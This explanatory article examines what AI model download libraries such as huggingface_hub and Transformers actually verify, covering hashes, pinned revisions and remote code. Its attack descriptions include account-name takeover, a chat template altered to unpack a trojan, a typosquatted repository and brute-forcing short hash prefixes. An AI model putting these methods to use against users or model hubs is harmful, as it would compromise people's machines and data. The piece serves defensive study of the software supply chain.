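# Security and verification checks in the client libraries that download AI models

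## What is a model client library, and what is it said to check?

A model client library is software on a user's own machine that downloads pre-trained models from an online service and, in many cases, also opens them ready for use. A pre-trained model is a neural network that someone has trained and released as a set of files, which other people can run as is or adapt to their own tasks. Training a large network from scratch takes a lot of money and computing time, so engineers often start from a released one. The services that store and distribute these models are called model hubs. The biggest, Hugging Face Hub, held 60,904 public models when Jiang, Synovic and colleagues counted them for *An Empirical Study of Artifacts and Security Risks* (2022). By October 2025 the number had passed two million, according to Hugging Face's *huggingface_hub v1.0* (2025).

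Someone who downloads a model and opens it is opening a stranger's files on a machine that may also hold passwords, customer records or source code. According to Jiang and colleagues, client libraries have features that protect against malicious models and malicious users, while hubs that distribute through GitHub leave that protection to GitHub. Testing this claim requires knowing what the files are and in what order a library handles them.

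### What a model consists of

Most of a model's size comes from its weights, the numbers learned in training. The weights are useless without the architecture, the arrangement of layers and operations that uses them. In a repository for Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running and adapting models, `config.json` records the architecture's settings, such as the number of layers, and `model.safetensors` holds the weights, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*. Large models' weights are split into several files, called shards, with an index that maps each group of weights to its shard.

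Language models also need a tokenizer, which turns text into the integers that the network takes as input. *Transformers Cheatsheet* gives an example in which the tokenizer for the model BERT turns "Hello world" into 101, 7592, 2088, 102, where the first and last numbers mark the beginning and end. The tokenizer has to match the model, so publishers normally ship the two together.

Some repositories also contain Python code. Transformers has built-in code for many architectures, but a publisher with a new design can put its code next to the weights and add an `auto_map` entry to `config.json` that points to it. *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (2026) describes this arrangement and notes that loading such a model downloads and executes the publisher's Python files. These files are called remote code.

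The format of the weight file also affects security. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, can run code when a program opens the file. Safetensors, a newer format, stores only the weights and a description of them.

### The library and its two jobs

Hugging Face has separate packages for downloading a model and opening it. `huggingface_hub` downloads models, and Transformers, which is built on it, opens them. A check could therefore be in either package, and a program that uses only `huggingface_hub` gets none of the checks in Transformers. The code in `huggingface_hub` was originally part of Transformers, and Hugging Face moved it into its own package in late 2020 so that other libraries could use it. Users downloaded the package 113.5 million times a month as of October 2025, and more than 200,000 GitHub repositories depend on it. The package changes quickly. Hugging Face's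 *huggingface-hub 1.25.1* (2026) lists four stable releases in July 2026 before that one.

Four terms recur in any account of such checks.

A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file, and it changes if the file changes. Comparing hashes shows whether two files match, but the check is reliable only if the expected hash comes from a trustworthy source. Someone who controls both the file and the published hash can replace both.

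A commit is a recorded state of a repository in Git, the version control system that Hugging Face bases its storage on. Each commit has its own hash. A branch such as `main` is a movable label for a commit, normally the newest, so the same label can lead to different files later. A request that gives a commit hash instead of a branch name uses a pinned revision.

A digital signature is data that proves that the holder of a certain key or account approved a file and that the file has not changed since. It gives no assurance that the holder is honest or competent.

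Arbitrary code execution is an attacker's ability to run any program on the victim's machine. The attacker can then usually do anything the victim's account can, including reading files and stealing passwords.

### One call, from name to running network

A Transformers user can load a ready-to-run network with one line of code, such as `AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("google/gemma-7b")`. That line runs the following steps.

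1. The library turns the name into a web address. Here `google` is the account and `gemma-7b` the repository. Unless the user gives a revision, the library requests `main`. If the owner has renamed the repository, the hub replies with the new address and the library follows it, at least in the version before 1.0 that Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download* reproduces. A check at this point could confirm that the name still leads to the account and the version that the user had in mind.

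2. If the user has logged in, the library attaches an access token, a secret string that identifies the account. The hub decides from the token whether to release a private model, or a gated one, whose files go only to logged-in users who meet the publisher's conditions. Any check on the person who downloads belongs here.

3. The library works out which files it needs. Transformers requests `config.json` first, partly in order to learn the current commit hash early, and for a model in shards it takes the names of the weight files from the index. The function `snapshot_download` in `huggingface_hub`, which fetches whole repositories, instead settles on one commit at the start and takes every file from it. In the forum thread *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, users who had read the source code concluded that Transformers does not always do the same: later downloads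 can still go by the branch name. A check could hold all the files to one commit.

4. For each file the library first requests some metadata, which Hugging Face defines in the code: the commit hash, the file's size, its location and an identifier known as an ETag. The location may be a content delivery network, a set of servers around the world that hold copies. Hugging Face's *Downloading files* specifies that the ETag is itself a hash, SHA-1 for files in ordinary Git storage and SHA-256 for large files. The library thus holds an expected fingerprint before the first byte of the file arrives, and could compare the finished download with it. The code from before version 1.0 does compare the size, and stops with an error if the size is wrong.

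5. The library stores the file in a cache on the user's disk, so that the next call need not download it again. The cache keeps file contents in one folder, under the ETag as file name, and keeps a second folder for each commit with links to those contents. A file name that looks like a SHA-256 hash is no proof that anyone computed the hash on this machine, because the name comes from the hub. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* sets out how a program should find a cached file, and the procedure consists of looking up the commit and the path. A check could recompute the hash at this point, to catch a file that has changed on disk.

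6. Transformers reads the configuration. If it names an architecture that the library knows, the library uses its own code. If it points to remote code, the user has to set the option `trust_remote_code=True` before the model will load. Hugging Face's *Loading models*, for Transformers 5.17.0, advises extra caution with such models and suggests a pinned revision, so that the code cannot change after the user has looked at it.

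7. Transformers builds the network and fills in the weights. It takes the safetensors file if the repository has one. The last place for a check is the moment before the weight file opens, when the library can still refuse the format.

The list simplifies the order of these steps. The library downloads, caches and reads the configuration before it downloads the weights. If the user has allowed the publisher's Python code, that code can therefore run before the weights arrive, and a check that runs only on the complete model comes too late to stop it.

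### What Jiang and colleagues claimed

The statement about client libraries comes from a short study that Jiang and colleagues at Purdue University and Loyola University Chicago presented at a workshop on software supply chains in November 2022. They searched Google for "machine learning model hub" and "deep learning model hub" and kept the eight hubs that met their definition and had a website and readable documentation. They then sorted these hubs by who may contribute.

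| Type | Who may contribute | Hubs, with number of models in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone, without review | Hugging Face (60,904) |
| Gated | Outsiders, after staff have checked the model | TensorFlow Hub (1,273), Model Zoo (1,211), PyTorch Hub (48), ONNX Model Zoo (11), Modelhub (6) |
| Commercial | The hub's own staff | NVIDIA NGC (450), MATLAB Model Hub (60) |

Here, a "gated" hub is one that restricts uploads, unlike a "gated model", which restricts downloads.

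A model client library gives reusers (people or programs that download a model made by someone else) a standard way to fetch and use models. Jiang and colleagues name TensorFlow Hub, PyTorch Hub and Hugging Face Transformers as examples. They write that client libraries provide "security and verification features to ensure that the model and reuser are not malicious", and refer to a later section of their paper for the details. ONNX Model Zoo and Model Zoo instead distribute models through GitHub, a service that stores files with their full history of changes. Such hubs, they write, rely on the host's security features and the user's technical skill.

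That later section is a case study of Hugging Face, and it lists four defences: permissions within an organisation's account, a verification badge for organisations, automatic malware scanning, and commit signing, which lets publishers sign changes to a repository. These are features of the hub and of how publishers use it, and Jiang and colleagues do not describe any of them as a step that the client library performs during a download. The only client feature in the section is that users of `huggingface_hub` and Transformers can request a file or model by commit hash. This keeps the version constant, and users can pick a commit that carries a valid signature. But they have to make that choice themselves, and pinning a revision does not protect them if that revision is already malicious.

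There is even less evidence for the other two libraries. Jiang and colleagues report that restricted access kept them from studying the practical security features of gated and commercial hubs, and TensorFlow Hub and PyTorch Hub are both gated. A general statement about client libraries therefore rests on the documentation of one hub. The paper's proposals for better scanning tools also mention a counterexample, a model on Hugging Face that could execute arbitrary code without warning when a user loaded it.

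Perhaps they meant the hub and its library as a single system, which would make the sentence imprecise but not absurd. In their next paper, *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023), Jiang, Synovic and colleagues separate the two more clearly. Their diagram of how models move through Hugging Face marks one main trust boundary, between what the user controls and what Hugging Face controls internally. The client library runs on the user's side, while the scanners and badges are on Hugging Face's side. This matters because a defence on the hub's side helps only if the hub is trustworthy and uncompromised, and only if the results reach the person who loads the model.

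### Two kinds of attacker, five questions

Jiang and colleagues divide attackers into insiders and outsiders, and who counts as each depends on the type of hub. At an open hub, an insider is a rogue employee, or anyone else with access to the servers, who can alter stored files directly. An outsider is an ordinary user, including the maintainer of a repository, who can upload a harmful model or publish one under a name easily confused with a famous one. At gated and commercial hubs, insiders are the maintainers with editing rights. Outsiders there can at most read the files, and are a threat mainly because they might steal a model by reconstructing it from its weights.

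The researchers are concerned about insiders at open hubs, and they say many of these hubs lack proper checksum verification. A checksum is a hash used to confirm that the downloaded file is the one the maker uploaded. They offer little evidence that the problem affects many hubs, since Hugging Face was the only open hub in their sample and they describe no test. They are right about the risk, though, because an insider may be able to change both the file and the expected hash if the hub supplies both. Only a value from outside the hub, such as the maker's signature, would then expose the swap.

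"Malicious" is also too broad a term to test for. Jiang and colleagues apply it both to files that carry hidden malware and to networks with a backdoor, which behave normally until a particular kind of input triggers the wrong output. A backdoored network can be stored in a well-formed weight file that runs no code, and inspecting names, hashes or formats will not reveal it. A library's checks could plausibly answer five narrower questions.

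| Question | Where a check could sit | What Jiang and colleagues describe |
|---|---|---|
| Is it the same file? | After the download, and again on reading the cache | A lack of proper checksums at many open hubs |
| Is it the same version? | When the library resolves the name | Choice of a commit hash, in the client |
| Is it from the stated maker? | Before the library opens any file | Organisation badges and commit signing, on the hub |
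| Is it safe to open? | Before configuration, code and weights load | Malware scanning, on the hub |
| Is the user acceptable? | When the hub receives the access token | Account permissions, on the hub |

Passing one of these checks does not guarantee passing the others. A file can match the hub's copy byte for byte and still come from an impostor, and a well-known company can publish a pickle file under its own verified name after an intruder has tampered with it. The 2022 paper offers the least on checking the user. Account permissions determine who may read a private repository or change a public one, but they do not show whether a person who downloads a public model intends harm.

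## Does the library check that the download matches the file on the hub?

An ordinary download with `huggingface_hub` checks that the file has the expected size but, over a standard HTTPS connection, does not check its hash. The library has the hub's value, the ETag, in advance, but it never computes the hash of the downloaded file, so a file with the right size and the wrong contents passes.

For HTTPS downloads, Hugging Face's library does not verify SHA-256 hashes, either in the code before version 1.0 or in the 1.x code of summer 2026, which is the version described below. OmniGenBench's *Model & Dataset Downloading*, from the manual of a genomics toolkit, nevertheless lists automatic SHA-256 verification as an advantage of fetching models with `snapshot_download`. The newest release on the Python package index is 2.2.0, of October 8, 2026, according to Hugging Face's *huggingface_hub*.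 The 2.x series moves to a different HTTP library, so anyone who depends on the details should check the last lines of `http_get` in their own copy.

### From the connection to the finished file

The library connects to the hub over HTTPS, which encrypts the traffic. The server presents a certificate that ties its encryption key to its domain name, and the connection fails if the certificate does not trace back to a trusted authority. HTTPS also attaches an authentication code to each piece of data, so the connection fails if someone alters the file in transit. This stops an attacker on a café's wireless network from swapping the weights. HTTPS does not detect changes made before the server sent the file or after the file reached the disk. If a user directs the library to a different server with the `HF_ENDPOINT` setting, the certificate confirms only that server's identity.

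Before version 1.0, the code stopped immediately if certificate verification failed during the metadata request. The 1.x code treats this failure like a lost connection, so it looks for a cached copy and raises an error only if there is none.

The metadata request is a HEAD request, which asks for a file's headers without the file. The library requires the reply to include a commit hash and an ETag. If the ETag is missing, the library returns an error message stating that it cannot "reliably ensure reproducibility". This check confirms only that the ETag is present, not that the file matches it. If the reply gives a download location on another domain, usually a content delivery network, the library removes the user's access token before sending a request there.

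The expected size comes from the same reply. Until September 2026, the library also treated a missing size as an error. It now checks the size against the response that carries the file, if that response gives one, according to Hugging Face's *huggingface-hub 1.31.0*. This change slightly weakens the only test of the contents on this route, but fewer downloads fail.

The library then writes the incoming data to a temporary file. If the connection drops, it waits a second and resumes from the last byte, and it gives up after five attempts without new data. When the download finishes, it compares the number of bytes in the file with the expected number. If they differ, it raises an error that begins "Consistency check failed" and lists network trouble as the usual cause. Otherwise, it moves the file into the cache.

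superbigtree's forum post *OSError* describes a case where the size check caught an incomplete download of Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta. One shard should have had 4,781,917,964 bytes, but only 1,295,450,257, about 27 per cent, had reached the disk, which was full. Without the check, a program that tried to load the truncated shard would have failed later and less clearly.

But if someone changes a single weight in that shard without changing the file's length, the size check won't detect it. This matters less for accidental changes, because HTTPS already catches damage in transit. Damage can still occur on the server, in the delivery network, in the user's memory or disk, or through a bug in the library. The size check does little to prevent a deliberate swap, because an attacker who can replace the stored file can usually make the replacement the same length or change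 the advertised size too.

One other check in the download code does address an attack, though it only covers where a file is saved, not its contents. A repository can contain a file name that leads out of the destination folder, so that the download overwrites something elsewhere on the machine. `hf_hub_download` and `snapshot_download` already refused such names on Windows, where the problem arose, but `HfFileSystem.get()` did not until Hugging Face fixed this in version 1.31.0.

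### Large files and Xet

Most large files instead go through Xet, Hugging Face's newer storage system, which splits files into chunks and stores each chunk only once, even if many files share it. In version 1.0, Hugging Face made the `hf_xet` package the standard way to transfer files. Without that package, the library falls back to HTTPS and rejects any file above 50 gigabytes.

A file in Xet has two hashes. One is the SHA-256 value that serves as the ETag. The other is Xet's own file hash, which the client sends to the storage server to request the file. Hugging Face's *Download Protocol* sets out what happens next:

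1. The server replies with an ordered list of pieces, called terms. Each term names a bundle of chunks (a "xorb"), the range of chunks to take from it, and the length those chunks should have after decompression.
2. The client downloads the bundles, or the parts it needs, from short-lived web addresses that permit only those parts.
3. It decompresses the chunks and adds up their lengths. If the total for a term differs from the stated length, the client must reject the file.
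4. It joins the pieces in order and writes them to disk.

In Hugging Face's example, a small file consists of one term with four chunks. The client downloads 131,072 bytes, and the chunks must total exactly 263,873 bytes after decompression. Checking the length of each term is stricter than checking only the length of the whole file, because length errors in two terms cannot cancel each other out. However, none of the steps compares the finished file with the hash that the client used to request it.

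The Xet protocol allows a client to check a download against the file on the hub, but the client can skip this check. IETF's *XET* (2025), a draft specification of the protocol, uses cryptographic hashes to identify all chunks, bundles and files, "enabling integrity verification". The Rust code behind the system, *xet-data 1.5.2*, includes a separate function that hashes local files without contacting a server, and its comments list verifying downloaded files as one use. This suggests, but does not prove, that Xet downloads do not routinely end with such a check.

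`hf_xet` may do more than the minimum that the published protocol requires, but the Python code of `huggingface_hub` adds no checks. It passes the Xet hash and the expected size to `hf_xet`, waits for the transfer to finish and moves the result into the cache. Any stronger guarantee would therefore have to come from `hf_xet`, which has its own version numbers (Hugging Face's *hf xet* lists release 1.8.0) and can change without a new version of `huggingface_hub`.

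### Files already on the disk

The library does not hash a cached file again before using it. If a program requests a pinned revision and the file is in the cache, the library returns the file's location without contacting the hub. The pin only selects a folder in the cache, so someone who can write to that folder can change the file, even if the user pinned the revision to get the same file every time.

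On a personal laptop this adds little risk, because an intruder with that access could also alter the library. It matters more on a research cluster where many people load models from one shared cache.

Accidents can damage a cache too. On some network file systems common in such clusters, including Lustre and GPFS, several programs can appear to lock the same file at once. Hugging Face's *huggingface-hub 1.18.0* describes how several downloads of the same model could then write to one temporary file and corrupt the cache without an error. The 2026 fix removes this cause of corruption by giving each download its own new temporary file, but a hash check after the download would have caught this corruption as well as damage from other causes.

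Version 1.22.0 added another check of the cache, though it tests only for completeness. `snapshot_download` now saves a list of each commit's files to disk. If the hub is unreachable and some requested files are missing, the function raises an error instead of silently returning the partial folder as it did before, according to Hugging Face's *huggingface-hub 1.22.0*.

The download code does compute a hash in one case. A user can have files placed in a folder of their choice instead of the cache. If a large file is already there and the library has no record of where it came from, the library computes the file's SHA-256 hash and compares it with the ETag. If they match, it skips the download to save bandwidth. If they differ, it downloads the file again and, over HTTPS, checks only the size of the new copy.

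### What `hf cache verify` adds

Since version 1.1.0, released in November 2025, users can properly compare a download with the files on the hub by running `hf cache verify`. The command takes a repository name, as in `hf cache verify gpt2`, and optionally a revision or a local folder. Hugging Face's *huggingface_hub v1.1.0* presents it as a way to make sure that the cache is intact and consistent with the hub.

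According to the developer's proposal for the change (hanouticelina, 2025), the command gets a list of the repository's files from the hub and matches them by path with the files on disk. It then computes the hash of each local file and compares it with the hub's value.

Like the ETag, that value is a SHA-256 hash for large files, which include nearly all weights, and Git's SHA-1 hash for smaller ones, such as `config.json` and most Python code. Git adds a short header with the file's length before the contents and hashes both, so a standard SHA-1 tool gives a different result.

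SHA-1 is also the weaker of the two. In 2017, researchers at CWI Amsterdam and Google produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. A dishonest publisher could in principle prepare a harmless file and a harmful one that share a hash. It is much harder for an outsider to make a file that matches the hash of somebody else's existing file, and nobody has shown how to do it for SHA-1. The weakness therefore matters little for corruption or for tampering with cached files, but it matters more if the publisher is the attacker.

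The command fails if a hash doesn't match, but by default it doesn't fail if files are missing or extra. Wauplin, who reviewed hanouticelina's proposal, argued that people often download only part of a repository, and that the command should not fail if the files they have are valid. For instance, many repositories hold the same weights in several formats, and a user needs only one. Wauplin wanted the command to warn about missing files, and about files that exist only on the user's machine, without failing. Users who want it to fail in these cases can add `--fail-on-missing-files` and `--fail-on-extra-files`.

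The default suits the problem the developers had in mind, a damaged cache. It works less well against an intruder, who could add a file to the folder without changing the existing ones. A program that loads whatever it finds there might then open the added file. Checking that a folder contains exactly what the hub lists requires both options.

Users also have to run the command themselves, before loading the model. Running it after `from_pretrained` is too late, because that call has already opened the model. It is safer to download the files with `hf download`, verify them, and then load the model from the cache.

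Checking the hash after every download would add little time. At one gigabyte a second, a plausible speed for SHA-256 on a recent processor, hashing the 4.8-gigabyte Llama shard takes about five seconds. The hub already supplies the hash that an automatic check would need, and *hf-fetch-model 0.9.3*, an unofficial client written in Rust, contains a function that compares a file's SHA-256 hash with the one in the hub's metadata.

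### Other libraries

Several other libraries do compare hashes, but two of the best known do so only if the programmer asks for it. PyTorch, the framework in which most published models run, has a function called `load_state_dict_from_url` that downloads a weight file. If the programmer sets `check_hash=True`, the function looks in the file's name for the first digits of a SHA-256 hash, such as `0676ba61` in `resnet50-0676ba61.pth`, a file for an image recognition network. It then hashes the download and stops if the first digits differ. If the name contains no hash digits, the function skips the check without a warning. It also does not check a file that is already on disk.

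Keras, another framework, has a download function named `get_file`. The programmer supplies the complete expected hash in the `file_hash` argument, and the function checks both new downloads and files it downloaded earlier against it.

ModelScope, Ollama and kagglehub check downloads automatically. ModelScope is a hub run by Alibaba, Ollama is a program for running language models locally, and kagglehub is the client for Google's Kaggle platform. According to ToolPry's *verify ai model downloads sha256 checksum*, Ollama verifies models during `ollama pull`, the command that fetches them, but does not verify files a user obtains elsewhere. ONNX's hub client, which downloads models from GitHub, also compares SHA-256 hashes.

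In the table, the rows for `huggingface_hub` describe the 1.x series, and the rows for the other libraries describe their releases of 2025.

| Library or command | What it compares | On by default? | Where the expected value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| `huggingface_hub`, over HTTPS | Size | Yes | The hub's reply |
| `huggingface_hub`, over Xet | Length of each piece, as the protocol requires | Yes | The Xet server |
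| `hf cache verify` | SHA-256 for large files, Git's SHA-1 for others | No | The hub's file list |
| PyTorch, `check_hash` | First 8 or more hexadecimal digits of SHA-256 | No, but torchvision, its image library, turns it on for its own models | The file name in the web address |
| Keras, `file_hash` | SHA-256 or MD5, an older hash | No, but Keras supplies a hash for many of its own models | The programmer's code, or Keras's |
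| kagglehub | MD5 | Yes, if the server sends a hash | The download response |
| ModelScope | SHA-256 | Yes | The hub's file metadata |
| Ollama | SHA-256 | Yes, for newly downloaded files | The registry's manifest, a list of the model's parts |

Hugging Face's library is the only hub client here that doesn't recompute a hash during an ordinary download. Users who want that check have to know to run a separate command.

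### How much protection eight digits give

A hexadecimal digit has 16 possible values and so represents 4 bits. Eight digits make 32 bits, which allow 2³² = 4,294,967,296 different values.

Checking the first eight digits of the hash is enough to catch accidental damage. The hash of a corrupted file is effectively random, so its first eight digits match the correct ones about once in 4.3 billion cases. If one download in 10,000 arrives damaged, which is a pessimistic guess, a damaged file would pass the check about once in 43 trillion downloads.

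An attacker can make a harmful file, change an unimportant detail, compute the hash, and repeat until the first eight digits match. On average this takes 4.3 billion attempts, and after that many the chance of success is about 63 per cent. The search takes around seven minutes at ten million attempts a second, or 50 days at a thousand a second, and the attacker can shorten it by dividing the work among many machines.

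The full hash has 64 digits, or 256 bits, and about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ possible values. At ten million attempts a second, the same search would take roughly 4 × 10⁶² years. PyTorch also accepts prefixes longer than eight digits, and with 16 digits the search would take about 58,000 years at that speed. The eight-digit convention detects broken downloads well, but it should not count as protection against someone who controls the file server.

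### Who supplies the expected hash

The checks in `hf cache verify`, kagglehub, ModelScope and Ollama detect corruption but not a dishonest or compromised service. All four take the expected hash from the same service that provides the model, so whoever controls that service can replace the file and the hash together, however long the hash is.

The missing check in `huggingface_hub` affects security as well as reliability. The hub's own server sends the metadata, including the ETag, but the file often comes from a content delivery network. If an attacker altered files in that network but could not alter the hub's replies, comparing the file with the ETag would expose the change. Over HTTPS, the library has both but does not compare them.

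PyTorch and Keras handle the models that come with their own libraries better, because the expected hash, or the file name that contains it, is in the source code of a package that the user installed earlier. An attacker who takes over the file server must also tamper with that package or, in PyTorch's case, find a file that matches eight digits of the hash. Keras mostly uses MD5 here. It is easy to create two files with the same MD5 hash, but it is still impractical to make a file that matches the hash of someone else's existing file. Against a compromised server, even a short or outdated hash from an independent source can therefore be more useful than a full SHA-256 value supplied by the hub. A digital signature from the model's maker would protect users further, since it need not depend on the hub or the package.

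Publishing the hash and the weights in separate places has a practical weakness, because people have to keep the two in agreement. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of pre-trained models, with 39 entries. Each model typically had a short GitHub page with the SHA-1 hash of the weights and a link to the weights themselves, which were usually on another server because they were too large for GitHub. Caffe, the framework the models were made for, came with a download script that checked the hash correctly.

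For one model, Network in Network, neither the listed hash nor the one it had replaced matched the file. Gu and colleagues suspected that the model's author had updated the weights and forgotten to update the hash. The page had 49 stars and 24 comments, but no comment mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues concluded that users were unlikely to notice tampering even when it made the hash invalid.

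The comments on one model are weak evidence for such a general conclusion. Some users may have seen the script fail and downloaded the file manually without commenting. That would also be worrying, because a forgotten update and a malicious replacement produce the same error, and users who are used to working around the first will probably work around the second. Another 22 pages in the collection listed no hash.

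## Can the model behind a name change without the library noticing?

Yes, if a program requests a model by name alone, `huggingface_hub` downloads whatever the hub currently has under that name, even if the files or the owner have changed since the last download. The library receives an identifier for the exact version each time and could compare it with the previous one, but it does not warn the user when they differ. Transformers prints a warning only when it downloads new Python code. Pinning a revision prevents most silent changes but does not help a user who started with the wrong name.

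### From a name to a commit

The `revision` argument selects a version of a repository by branch name, tag or commit hash, according to Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*. Publishers often use a tag, such as `v1.0.0`, to mark a release. A tag stays on its commit when the owner adds new commits, but the owner can delete it and recreate it on another commit. Only a commit hash fixes the contents, because Git computes it from the files and the history before them. For a large weight file, the commit holds a short pointer that includes the file's SHA-256 hash, so the commit hash covers the weights too.

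The two calls below request the same file. The second uses an example hash from *Download files from the Hub*, Hugging Face's guide for version 1.2.2.

```python
hf_hub_download(repo_id="lysandre/arxiv-nlp", filename="config.json")

hf_hub_download(repo_id="lysandre/arxiv-nlp", filename="config.json",
                revision="877b84a8f93f2d619faa2a6e514a32beef88ab0a")
```

If the owner now pushes a new `config.json` to `main`, the next time the program runs, the first call returns the new file and the second still returns the old one. The hash must have all 40 characters, because Git's seven-character short form does not work.

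In the first call, the library has enough information to detect the change. Its cache contains a file for each branch or tag the user has requested, with the hash of the commit that the label last pointed to. When `main` moves, the library overwrites the old hash with the new one without showing a message.

An attacker has used such a change to activate malware. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models. Two came from an account called Mir2k, which had hidden a Windows trojan in its model files. At first nothing activated the trojan. The account later changed the chat template, a small script in the file that formats each prompt, so that the model's replies included a command that would unpack the malware. *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face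 Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) dates that change to November 26, 2026, and reports a total of 1,946 downloads for the two models. Users who had pinned an earlier commit would have kept the harmless template, but would still have had the trojan on disk.

### Which files a pin covers

The `revision` argument to `from_pretrained` in Transformers applies to the configuration, the weights and any Python code in the same repository. It also prevents a load from mixing two versions if the owner pushes a change midway. The tokenizer needs its own `revision` argument, because programs normally load it with a separate call.

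Baseten, a company that hosts models, recommends pinning a revision for "model weights and associated code". This advice works if the code is in the same repository as the weights, but the `auto_map` entry in `config.json` can name a second repository, possibly under another account, and Transformers will fetch the Python files from there.

Transformers has a separate argument, `code_revision`, for this case. Hugging Face's *dynamic_module_utils.py*, the part of Transformers that fetches remote code, chooses the version of the code as follows:

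1. If the user gives a `code_revision`, the library uses it.
2. If not, and the code is in the model's own repository, the library uses the model's `revision`.
3. If not, and the code is in another repository, the library uses the newest commit on that repository's `main` branch.

In the third case, a call with pinned weights runs code from another repository, whose owner can change it at any time. The user can see this in `config.json`, where the other repository's name comes before the file name, separated by two hyphens.

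The same file contains the only warning about changed content. When Transformers downloads a new version of a repository's Python code, it lists the files, advises the user to check them for malicious additions and suggests pinning a revision. But the same warning appears on the first download, so users may learn to ignore it. The program also runs the code immediately after the warning, without pausing. And Transformers prints the warning only if the caller gave no revision for the code, so a program that explicitly requests `revision="main"` gets no warning, even though the code on `main` can change.

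A pin also doesn't affect anything the publisher's code itself downloads. If that code calls `from_pretrained` on another model without specifying a revision, the second model can change while the first stays fixed.

### When an abandoned name gets a new owner

So far the model's owner has stayed the same, but a stranger can also take over a model's name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Palo Alto Networks' threat research team Unit 42, described how in *Model Namespace Reuse*. When a user or organisation deletes a Hugging Face account, the account's name becomes available again. Someone else can register it and create a repository with the old model's name. Every program that still requests the old name then downloads the new owner's files.

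If the owner deleted the account without transferring the model, programs that use the model fail at first because the hub returns a 404 "not found" error. This gives their developers a reason to investigate before anyone takes the name. If the owner transferred the model to another account before deleting the old one, the programs keep working because the hub redirects requests for the old name to the new one.

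Saraf and Balassiano illustrate the second case with an invented company, DentalAI, which publishes a model for finding tooth decay. A competitor buys DentalAI, moves the model to its own account and deletes the old account. Hospital software that requests `DentalAI/toothfAIry` keeps working because the old address redirects to the new one. Then an attacker registers the name DentalAI and uploads a model called `toothfAIry`. Because a real repository now exists at the old address, the redirect stops and the software loads the attacker's model without producing an error.

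Saraf and Balassiano tested the attack on two cloud services. Google's Vertex AI lets customers deploy models from Hugging Face and puts a green check mark beside those it has verified as deployable. Some models on the list belonged to accounts that no longer existed. Saraf and Balassiano registered one of these account names, uploaded a model with code that connected back to their own server, and deployed it through Vertex AI. This gave them access to the container running the model, which had limited reach within Google's cloud. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they obtained the permissions of the endpoint, the service that runs the deployed model. They later removed the harmful code from both models.

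Kaggle's catalogue also listed several models whose names could be re-registered, though Saraf and Balassiano do not report taking one over there. A search of GitHub found thousands of open-source projects, some of them well known, that referred to such names. Saraf and Balassiano do not say how many of these projects had pinned a commit, so an attacker may be able to reach fewer of them.

Google changed its service after Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025. It now scans daily for models whose author has disappeared and marks them "verification unsuccessful", which blocks deployment. This gives an attacker less time to act, but the scan would probably miss a name that someone had registered again before it ran. Saraf and Balassiano also discussed the problem with Microsoft and Hugging Face, but they describe no change by either company and write that the risk still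 exists. Hugging Face could remove most of the risk by permanently retiring the names of deleted accounts, though this would leave some good names unused.

A customer who deploys a model from a cloud catalogue usually doesn't call the client library, so the catalogue's operator has to pin the model. Google attached its check mark to a name, and the contents behind that name could change after Google had verified them.

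### When a pinned revision helps

Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning a commit but did not test this against their own attack. It should work because the way Git computes hashes makes it impractical for the new owner of a name to create a different commit with the old hash. A request for the old hash fails if the new repository lacks that commit, and returns the original files if the attacker has copied the original repository with its history. The hash in Saraf and Balassiano's sample call has only 16 characters, presumably as a placeholder, and anyone who copies the pattern needs the full 40.

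The table assumes that the hub itself is honest and that the user's machine has no cached copy.

| What happens | Request by name alone | Request with a full commit hash |
|---|---|---|
| The owner pushes a change to `main` | New files | Original files |
| The owner moves a tag | New files, if the program requests that tag | Original files |
| The owner renames or transfers the repository | Newest files, through the redirect | Original files, through the redirect |
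| The owner deletes the account | Error | Error |
| A stranger registers the deleted name | The stranger's files | Error, or the original files |
| An impostor published the repository in the first place | The impostor's files | The impostor's files |

The library does not check that the files it receives belong to the commit it requested, so pinning a commit protects against the people who control a repository but not against someone who controls the hub's servers.

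Someone who looks up a commit hash after an attacker has taken over the name will pin the attacker's version. Pinning also keeps out corrections, including security fixes, until the user chooses a newer commit, which may be one reason many developers don't pin.

For sensitive systems, Saraf and Balassiano suggest scanning the model and then copying the whole repository to storage the organisation controls. This takes more work but removes dependence on the name, and the copy remains available if the owner deletes the original. They also advise developers to search their own code for model names that strangers could register, including in comments and default settings, where people tend to overlook them.

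### Names that were wrong from the start

No version check protects a user who requests an impostor's repository by that repository's exact name. The most prominent case in 2026 was a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. The real repository is `openai/privacy-filter`, according to The Hacker News (2026). The fake was `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, and its description was nearly identical to the original and included a link to OpenAI's documentation.

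*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) is the original report by HiddenLayer, an AI security company that found the repository on May 7, 2026. The repository had reached first place on Hugging Face's trending models list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Its description included instructions to copy the repository and run a script by hand. On Windows, this script installed a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

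HiddenLayer considers the repository's figures, including its 244,000 downloads, "almost certainly artificially inflated". The evidence is strong for the likes, since 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names that followed one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. The download count does not show how many machines were infected, and nobody has published a reliable number. The inflated figures can still mislead users, who often take popularity as a sign that a model is genuine.

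Users ran the script themselves, so a check when Transformers loads a model would not have stopped this attack, but a warning about the publisher during the download might have.

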